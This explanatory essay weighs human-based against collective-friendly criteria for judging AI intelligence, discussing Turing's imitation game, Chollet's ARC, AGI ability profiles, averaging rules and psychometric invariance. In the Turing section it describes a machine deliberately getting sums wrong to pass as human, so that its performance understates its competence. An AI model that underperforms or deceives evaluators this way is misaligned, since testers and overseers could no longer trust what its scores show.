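# Whether AI systems should be judged by human-like cognition or by criteria that also fit collective and distributed intelligence

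## What exactly is in dispute?

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how to judge machine intelligence. Many tests of artificial intelligence (AI) use a "human yardstick", which means they take their tasks, pass marks or idea of good thinking from people. Critics reply that such tests misjudge systems that work in unfamiliar ways. A related disagreement is about what to test. Examiners usually test one model at a time, but companies now run systems that combine many models with software tools and human supervisors. Some researchers therefore look for criteria that would also fit a collective, such as a research team, a firm or a network of machines.

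A mathematical result from September 2026 shows how much the verdicts can differ. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. An internal AI system had produced the proof, and the company added a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. According to The Week's *Proof*, a survey of press opinion, 10,000 AI agents (programs that work through a task over many steps) took 88 hours to find the proof.

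Someone who judges AI by results mainly needs to know whether the proof is correct, and the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University applied the same standard to a later OpenAI result, on the Riemann hypothesis. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," he wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

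Someone who considers how the answer was produced may reach a different verdict. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", and Sophia Chen, in a Wired article summarised by The Week, contrasted the company's "brute force" with the deliberate method of mathematicians. Their complaint was mainly about what such a proof does for mathematics. It becomes a claim about intelligence if one adds the premise that a vast search by machines is not thinking, even when it ends in a correct proof.

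Some facts about the proof are still disputed. Two mathematicians say that it drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, a flaw that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* calls unlikely to be fatal. But the two judges could agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree about what it shows about the system. They would also have to decide whether they were judging one agent or all 10,000.

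### Models, agents and the software around them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. By repeating this prediction, it can write an essay, a proof or a computer program. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. For example, it might run a program, read the error message and try again. The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or divide a task.

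*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which all of these are visible. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Sumner, who created it, works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral witness. He wanted to translate some 535,000 lines of code from one programming language into another. One instance of Claude wrote each piece. At least two others, which saw the new code but none of the writer's reasoning, checked it for faults, and a round of corrections followed. When Sumner first ran this process on all the files at once, the instances began to undo each other's work, because they shared one copy of the files and used commands that shelve or discard changes. He had the instructions in the harness rewritten but did not change the model. The translation then went ahead, with 64 instances running in parallel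 at one stage, and the project took 11 days.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because every system takes the same test and anyone can repeat it. Sumner used Bun's test suite, which has about a million separate checks, in a similar way, but to find out whether the translation worked rather than to compare systems.

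### Four separate claims

A person who wants to judge AI "by human standards" may mean any of the following:

- Tests should consist of tasks that people do.
- Testers should set a machine's score against human scores.
- A result counts only if the system reached it in a human-like way.
- The thing under test should be a single individual.

An ordinary school exam satisfies all of them at once, which may be why people so easily mistake them for one idea. With machines, some of them can hold without the others.

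Sumner's project meets the demand for human tasks and does not depend on any of the others. Translating a large program is work that people do, and he estimates that a small team would need a full year. The pass mark was the test suite, not human scores, and code that passed would have counted however it was produced. Sumner borrowed the division between writer and reviewer from human practice, but he used it because it caught faults. Dozens of instances shared the job.

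A tester may also want human scores on tasks that have no place in ordinary life. Chollet cites research on a route-finding puzzle in which people find the shortest path through a small set of points almost perfectly. When researchers asked for the longest path instead, people did worse than one of the simplest algorithms, which always goes to the farthest remaining point. The human score is a useful reference here, and a tester can use it without taking a view on how a machine should solve the puzzle or how many machines may take part.

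A human-like process is a separate requirement. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends a version of it in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He imagines a look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to anything a person might type. Its answers would be as good as ours, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. In his view, we credit others with intelligence when we have good reason to think they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do. On this account, high scores cannot make up for the wrong process, and a system that reasoned as people do but scored badly could presumably still count as intelligent.

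The post was about a February 2026 Comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who hold almost the reverse view. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that we judge other people by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that current language models qualify by that standard. So they accept human tasks and human scores but reject the requirement of a human-like process. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they regard the brain as only one form of cognitive architecture.

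Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought this inconsistent. The authors dismiss the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias" (judging a non-human system by human standards without a reason for applying them), although their own definition uses people as the standard. Separating the claims answers part of his objection, since a definition can take its list of tasks from people without requiring a system to do them the way people do. But some of the cognitive tasks that people do involve moving a body, and the authors still need to explain why they exclude those.

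Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, also considers the process behind the output, but not whether it resembles human thought. He argues that statistical text prediction already explains what a language model writes, so its behaviour gives no reason to infer intelligence as well. One could agree that the process matters and still accept that some quite inhuman process would qualify as intelligent.

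It is also possible to require that a system be tested as a single individual without requiring that it resemble a human. A buyer choosing between two language models has good reason to test each without helpers that might cover for its weaknesses, even on tasks that no person would attempt and that have no human score for comparison. Others require human likeness but reject the individual as the standard. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to measuring AI against an individual person, because human achievements rest on shared language, institutions and learning across generations. Yet they still judge AI by its likeness to humans in groups, and find it lacking because it has no body, forms no social bonds and takes no part in shared moral reasoning. They also write that AI systems process information in isolation.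 That is hard to reconcile with Sumner's project a few months later, in which instances corrected one another's code, though code review is far from the social life they have in mind.

### Turing's game and the objection he raised himself

Much of this argument goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

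The tasks in this game are human ones, since the questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The machine's score is measured against the man's success at the same deception. The rules don't specify how the machine arrives at its answers, and the typed messages hide its appearance and voice. The game has one machine player, but Turing did not assume that a machine must be a single physical unit. Later in the paper he adds the storage of two computers to get the capacity of "the resultant machine", and nothing in the rules prevents ten thousand computers from answering through a single teleprinter.

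Turing then raised an objection that he called very strong. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. In the same way, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and fail for that reason. Turing replied that the objection need not trouble us if somebody nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

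Turing's answer covers only machines that pass the imitation game. It treats success as good evidence of thinking, but failure remains ambiguous, since a machine may fail because it cannot think or because it thinks in a way that does not look human. People who cite the game as a test that any intelligent machine must pass are making a stronger claim than Turing defended.

Turing also saw a further problem, which is that a machine with the right program would deliberately make mistakes if the interrogator set sums to catch it out. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and Turing doesn't comment on the error. When a machine gets sums wrong on purpose, its performance (how well it does on a test) understates its competence (what it can do under ideal conditions).

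The gap between the two can also come from how researchers set up a test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then chose the one that seemed human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 36% of its games when it had only brief instructions. They chose it in 73%, far more often than the real person, when the researchers also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The model was the same in both conditions, so anyone who had run only the first would have badly underrated what it could do.

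It is less clear that the higher figure measures intelligence. Small talk occurred in 61% of the games, and interrogators cited style of language and flow of conversation much more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their choices. Jones and Bergen describe the game as fundamentally a test of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar outcome in Finnish, where judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference.

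Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a forecast, separate from the test itself, though writers sometimes treat 70% as the pass mark.

### Markets, companies and science

Turing was thinking of a machine that works unlike a person. In 2019, Chollet extended the worry to things that are not single machines. Markets, companies and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, because they achieve goals in a wide range of environments and adapt when circumstances change. We still do not call them intelligent, he writes, "simply because they aren't sufficiently human-like". He makes the same point about octopus camouflage, which is complex and adaptable but unlike anything people do.

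If he is right, the questions of human likeness and collectives are connected in practice, even though the claims are logically separate. People who require human likeness will tend to exclude companies and networks without arguing that intelligence must belong to an individual. Someone who drops that requirement but keeps a broad definition based on goals and environments needs another reason to include single machines and exclude collectives.

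Chollet offers this as an observation about how people talk, and he does not conclude that AI research should stop using humans as a reference. His proposal measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, over a range of tasks that overlaps with the human range. A rival explanation for how people talk is that they may not call a market intelligent because it has no aims of its own, however well it allocates goods.

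That explanation depends on whether a system has agency, meaning that it acts as one agent with aims that it pursues, and not just on what it can do. Engineers call a model an "AI agent" when it works through a list of jobs with the help of tools, even if all its aims come from the user, so the term does not establish agency in this sense. Chen and his co-authors distinguish agency from capability. "Intelligence does not require autonomy," they write in a passage quoted at Daily Nous, and they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter there, objected that, on a plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations.

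Conner's view would change what deserves to be called general intelligence, but people could still measure what a system can do before deciding whether it has aims. The Navier–Stokes proof, if it stands, is evidence about the capability of 10,000 AI agents and the software that connected them, though it doesn't show whether they also formed a single agent with a purpose of its own.

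## Why measure machines against people at all?

Chollet thinks people have a poor reason for refusing to call markets and companies intelligent, yet he also carefully defends measuring intelligence against a human standard. He writes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He argues that a high score proves little by itself and that nothing can be intelligent at every possible task, so anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a range of tasks. He thinks the human range is the only one we know how to assess for now, though he does not claim that human thinking is the only kind or the best kind.

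### Skill can be bought

In 1973 the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell listed what chess demands of human players, including search, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same general abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without them. What its builders learned applied to similar board games and little else. Chollet concludes that skill at a task known in advance is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can build a system for that task without giving it general abilities.

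Developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge, which François Chollet calls "priors", as IBM's engineers did. They can also use training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people well below champion level to find reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

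The extreme case is a program that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response, then copies the response from the stored situation closest to the new one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game. It resembles the look-up table that Maudlin imagined. Chollet objects to it because it would fail as soon as the game changed, not because it works unlike a human mind.

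Skill is much better evidence of general ability in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. That inference depends on how people acquire skills, so it fails for a machine that acquired them another way. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that critics raise the standard whenever a machine succeeds. It is a good answer for chess, but it doesn't justify dismissing every future success, since the critic still has to show that developers produced the skill through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data.

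### Nothing is good at everything

If intelligence is an ability to learn, a tester still has to say what the system should be able to learn. The answer can't be "anything at all", because under the No Free Lunch theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight.

Suppose a program sees black, white, black, white and has to guess the next colour. If every continuation is equally likely, "black" and "white" are each right half the time, so noticing the pattern gives no advantage. A method can beat chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it is used on.

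Chollet points out that the theorem does not settle the matter. Our universe has particular laws of physics, so some conceivable problems arise more often than others. One method could in principle be good at all the problems that do arise, and human intelligence might be that method. He uses an analogy with physical fitness to argue that it isn't.

Chollet thinks the mind's abilities are general in the same limited way as the body's. If we tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, those who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others, so we could sensibly speak of general fitness. The human body evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but even the fittest person would be helpless on the surface of Venus. The mind likewise copes with far more than it evolved for, but only with a small part of what is possible. People are good at packing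 shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four. They also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or plan more than a few years ahead.

The analogy makes Chollet's conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. Some of his examples are limits of a single person working without aids, such as the difficulty with multiplication, which pen and paper remove. He accepts in a footnote that people become more general when they pool their efforts over time or use external aids. He calls this gain incremental but doesn't measure it, which matters for judging groups.

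Chollet then concludes that AI researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, because we can only meaningfully assess human-relevant tasks at present. "Human-relevant" could mean tasks that people can do, or tasks whose results people want. Biologists want to know how proteins fold, for example, although nobody can work it out well unaided. The argument so far supports choosing tasks whose results people want. Chollet's reason for staying within human abilities is more practical, since a fair comparison between two systems needs tasks that both can learn. Someone who doesn't want to compare machines with people can accept the rest of his argument and still choose tasks beyond human ability.

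### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the tasks' "generalisation difficulty". He says researchers can use this definition to design better tests, but doesn't claim it is the one true definition.

To quantify these ideas, he starts from the shortest program that solves a task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. Repeating lessons that the system has already absorbed adds no experience, so the definition does not penalise a fast learner for a repetitive course.

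Generalisation difficulty measures how much a task's solution differs from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet gives an example in which a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. A task has high generalisation difficulty when a learner that prepares only for what it has already seen will fail on new cases in this way.

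Leaving out some detail about the different courses of training that a system might go through, each task contributes this amount to the score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is its average score over all the tasks in the chosen range. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with the same generalisation difficulty and priors worth 0.2 each. If one needs experience worth 0.2 and the other 0.6, the first scores twice as high.

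The formula takes people into account through "value", a weight that the tester attaches to each task. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet suggests giving high weights to tasks that matter in human life and zero to those that don't. Another tester could choose other weights and keep the rest of the formula. It doesn't require a system to learn as people do or to be a single machine.

### The ARC tests

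Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, and Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is meant to control for them by design. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red object until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to apply the rule to produce the second grid, including its height and width. Only an exact answer counts, and the original rules allow three attempts.

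Chollet tried to design puzzles that require only knowledge that developmental psychologists consider innate in people, namely knowledge of objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words, or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. Every task is different, and he kept 200 of the original 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them. He judged that a typical person can solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice.

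ARC therefore takes its tasks and assumed knowledge from people but allows any method of solution. A program that searched through thousands of possible rules would get full credit for a correct grid.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI released in 2025, have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% in May 2025. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports about 10% and 18% for two versions of its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, gives 95.0%. These figures come from different testers, including OpenAI itself, but differences in testing are unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

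A score near 100% shows that a machine can now solve a kind of puzzle meant to resist memorisation. This is strong evidence against the view that current methods could never get beyond close copies of their training data. In 2019 Chollet himself described deep-learning systems as capable only of "local" generalisation, meaning that they could handle new cases only if they had seen many similar ones, though he left open the possibility that later methods might do better.

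A high ARC score is weaker evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition. The score is the fraction of tasks solved, which measures skill, the numerator in his formula, but not how much knowledge or practice went into the system. Chollet wanted a test that no one could practice for, but the format is now famous, and developers can train on similar puzzles even if they never see the private ones. We can't tell from the score alone whether OpenAI did this, or how much it helped. Chollet also wanted test designers to establish how well success on a benchmark predicts success at real tasks, and a high score on grid puzzles does not show this.

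ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, is similarly cautious. It said in September 2026 that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as broadly capable as a person), although the model had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the tests, depending on the harness.

### The well-educated adult

Another way to compare machines with people is to list the main human mental abilities and test a machine on each. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence and that psychologists have spent decades building tests that separate one human ability from another.

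Hendrycks and colleagues adapt their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many modern intelligence tests follow. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on some groups of tests are especially strongly correlated. Psychologists used patterns like these to infer a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The adapted list has ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 points signifies AGI.

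| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
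| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, so we can't infer much about today's best systems from its 57 points. Its scores on individual abilities are more interesting than the total: it got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers often hide such gaps with workarounds they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't remember last week's conversation may get by if its user gives it the whole transcript again, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall.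 They consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle. But office workers also rely on notes and filing systems, so the objection needs evidence that the workarounds fail in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

Their method goes against a warning Chollet gave in 2019. He wanted AI researchers to learn from psychological testing but to use its list of abilities only as inspiration, because psychologists still disagree about the list and he thought it perhaps "overly anthropocentric". He also advised against testing abilities that come mainly from experience, such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently should have no trouble acquiring them.

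General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. Hendrycks and colleagues say that models benefit from vast amounts of training data in these domains. By Chollet's standard, then, about half of GPT-5's score comes from the kind of skill that developers can most easily produce with more training data.

The two approaches have different purposes, which is a partial defence. Chollet wants to know how well a system learns, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether it can already do what an educated person can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Even so, some of their tasks are oddly specific to people, such as a speed test that involves drawing as many circles as possible with a computer mouse. A deeper problem is that the model of abilities comes from human data, and its structure may not hold for machines. The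 tests may therefore lack measurement invariance, meaning that they may not relate to the underlying ability in the same way in people and machines.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores alongside the total. Fourati also wants to change how the total is calculated, because an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another.

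Fourati uses a family of averages controlled by a number, p. Each one raises every score to the power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 the rule becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. His "coherence-based" measure is the average of the results for all values of p between −1 and 1.

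Imagine two systems. Steady scores 60 in all ten domains, while Spiky scores 100 in seven domains and 10 in the other three.

| Averaging rule | Steady | Spiky |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60 | 73 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 27 |
| Coherence-based measure | 60 | 50 |

Spiky is clearly ahead on the ordinary average and behind on every other measure, although neither system's abilities have changed. When Fourati applied his measure to the published profiles, GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58%, the average he gives for it, to 24%.

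The right rule depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati argues that they often can't, since human reasoning depends on working memory, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. That supports a stricter rule for any system claimed to be general. But it is less clear that a language model's abilities depend on one another in this way. And a company that needs only the seven things Spiky does perfectly would be better off buying Spiky than Steady.

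The measure has a technical weakness too. A zero in any domain makes both the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His results depend heavily on the number he chooses. Using one percentage point would have given GPT-5 a coherence score of about 36% instead of 24%. Few people would see a practical difference between memory scores of zero and one percent, so a precise coherence score deserves little trust when the profile contains a zero.

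Fourati also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 scores than its ordinary average is. That isn't much support, because percentages on two unrelated tests can be close by accident. ARC scores have also risen so far since then that a model like Astra would need a coherence score of about 95% to match them.

How AGI is defined can matter even more than the choice of average. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that a definition based on performance would support the claim, while definitions based on human ability profiles or on efficient learning would not. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and he says others need to repeat the exercise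 before it counts as validated.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. In their view, people are good at what mattered for their survival and fail to notice how much else there is: "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots." Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

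Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right about people, but it doesn't show that "general" is the wrong word for an ability that covers an unusually wide range, which is how most people use the word.

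Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". But this admission is a premise of his argument. Because human intelligence is specialised, a tester has to say which tasks count and can't compare every system on a single absolute scale. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore agree with Chollet about the facts and object mainly to the word "general".

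They expect this reply. They say that words matter when those words define the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that people are general has led researchers to make imitating people their goal. This is a fair criticism of a scale that ends at the well-educated adult. On the scale from Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that proves new theorems and one that only does calculus well can both get 10 points for mathematics. But the criticism is unfair to Chollet, who says explicitly that machines could learn more efficiently than people or over a wider range of tasks.

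Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative. A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also supply useful skills that people lack. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's efficient learning. The definition still uses people as a yardstick, because a system must exceed them and someone has to decide what is important.

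There is also reason to test machines on tasks that no person can do. For some of these, a tester can mark the machine's work without a human answer. For example, a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure, and a computer can check a formal proof. Human scores would then show how far a machine had surpassed people, but they would not limit what the test could measure.

### Human-like is not the same as human-level

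Some researchers do want machines that resemble people, and for them human data are much harder to replace. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates two terms that people often confuse. A "human-level" system is as accurate as people are, while a "human-like" system gives similar answers, makes similar mistakes and is unsure about similar things. Turing's machine became more human-like, but no more capable, by getting sums wrong on purpose to pass as a person.

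Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by what a system does, and they accept that a machine could reach human-like judgements through internal processes quite unlike a person's. This requirement is weaker than Maudlin's, and experimenters can test it directly by comparing the machine's answers with people's.

Researchers found that benchmark designers often skip the comparison with people. They took 30 items from each of nine well-known benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. The benchmarks list a single correct answer for each item, but people's responses agreed with it only 69.7% of the time on average. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, which is worse than guessing. For example, the official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive",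 but people gave the remark an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since people answered with sliders instead of choosing one option. But a model that matched the official answer on an item like that one would be less like most of the people in the study. Ying and colleagues therefore say that anyone who claims a system is human-like must collect answers from people, and they recommend keeping the full spread of those answers. If 60 people in 100 find a joke funny, a model that says "funny" every time doesn't reflect the other 40.

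Human-like systems have practical uses. People find it easier to work with a machine whose behaviour they can predict, and a company that tests a product on simulated customers needs them to react as real customers would, mistakes included.

Ying and colleagues say that this advice may not apply in the same way to tests of capability such as theorem proving, protein structures or ARC, which they describe as a test at the level of the best human experts. That description is odd, because Chollet meant ordinary people to solve ARC puzzles. A better reason for the exception is that an ARC puzzle has a correct answer. When a task has a correct answer, a tester can mark the machine's work without asking what most people would say, and a system that copied human errors would do worse.

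## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

People usually set tests to learn what test-takers can do beyond answering the questions on them, but a machine's correct answers don't show this. When a student passes an algebra exam, her teacher infers that she could solve thousands of other equations, because students who can't do so rarely pass. Several groups of researchers doubt that this inference works for language models. They have turned to psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, which deals with a similar problem in comparing groups of people.

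### How psychologists build a test

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare giving a language model a human test with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody concludes from a reading of zero that the robot is dead. To explain what gives a test score its meaning, they describe how psychologists construct a personality questionnaire such as the Big Five Inventory-2.

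Psychologists try to explain differences in behaviour by proposing a small number of underlying traits. The Big Five model has extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and open-mindedness. Nobody can observe these traits directly, so psychologists write statements, or "items", that people should accept or reject depending on how much of a trait they have. They give the items to a sample of the people the test is for, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which answers rise and fall together. If the answers to the extraversion items don't, they rewrite those items and try again. They also hold back some of the answers to check that the items work on data that wasn't used to choose them. They can use a score to predict how someone from the same population will behave only after this calibration.

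Tests made for people were validated on people, so the links between test items and traits may not hold for a language model. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. It can also happen between groups of people, which is why nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess young children. Sühr and colleagues also worry about construct mismatch, where the trait itself may not exist in the new subject. The Big Five model summarises how the personalities of people with bodies and social lives differ, and a trait such as anxiety may have no counterpart in a language model.

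*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, deals with construct mismatch by defining a model's personality as a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an inner state. This definition sensibly avoids overclaiming, but a tester still has to show that the pattern exists and that a human questionnaire can detect it.

### Equal totals, different traits

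Sühr and colleagues use a standard equation for the score on a single item:

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero. The loading is the number of points each extra unit of the trait adds, and the noise is everything else that affects the answer. Measurement invariance holds if two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they come from. In this equation, that means the intercept, the loading and the spread of the noise must be the same in both groups.

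Suppose a reasoning test has two items, and every intercept is 2. For people, the loadings are 3 on the first item and 1 on the second. For machines, both loadings are 1. Leaving out the noise, a person and a machine could get these results:

| | First item | Second item | Total | Level of trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 | 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Machine | 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 8 | 2 |

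The totals are equal, although the machine has twice as much of the trait. A total can also overstate the trait. A system that scored 4 on each item by default, with loadings of zero, would also get 8, however well or badly it reasoned.

In real research nobody can see the last column, so researchers have to estimate the loadings from how the items vary together across many test-takers, then check whether the two groups' estimates agree. They sometimes settle for a weaker condition called metric invariance, in which the loadings match but the intercepts may differ. If even metric invariance fails, either the test is faulty for one of the groups or the trait works differently there. Sühr and colleagues point out that in both cases the score can't be used to compare the groups.

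### GPT-4 takes a personality test

Sühr and colleagues give the example of one questionnaire item, on whether the test-taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item should reflect open-mindedness and little else. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 and no other loading exceeded 0.22. When the researchers gave the whole questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, with some randomness in its answers, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, about the same as the 0.24 on neuroticism. With scores and traits on a standard scale, the square of a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's scores on the item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

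This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human loadings are based on differences among 470 people, but the model's are based on differences among one model's repeated answers. One person who took the test 100 times might not show the Big Five pattern either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when they had a model answer as different characters to create more variation.

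Other studies found problems that don't depend on repeated runs of one model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which three language models tended to agree with both an item and its opposite, an effect as large as 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The paper also describes a 2024 finding that models gave more socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on, and that more capable models did this more.

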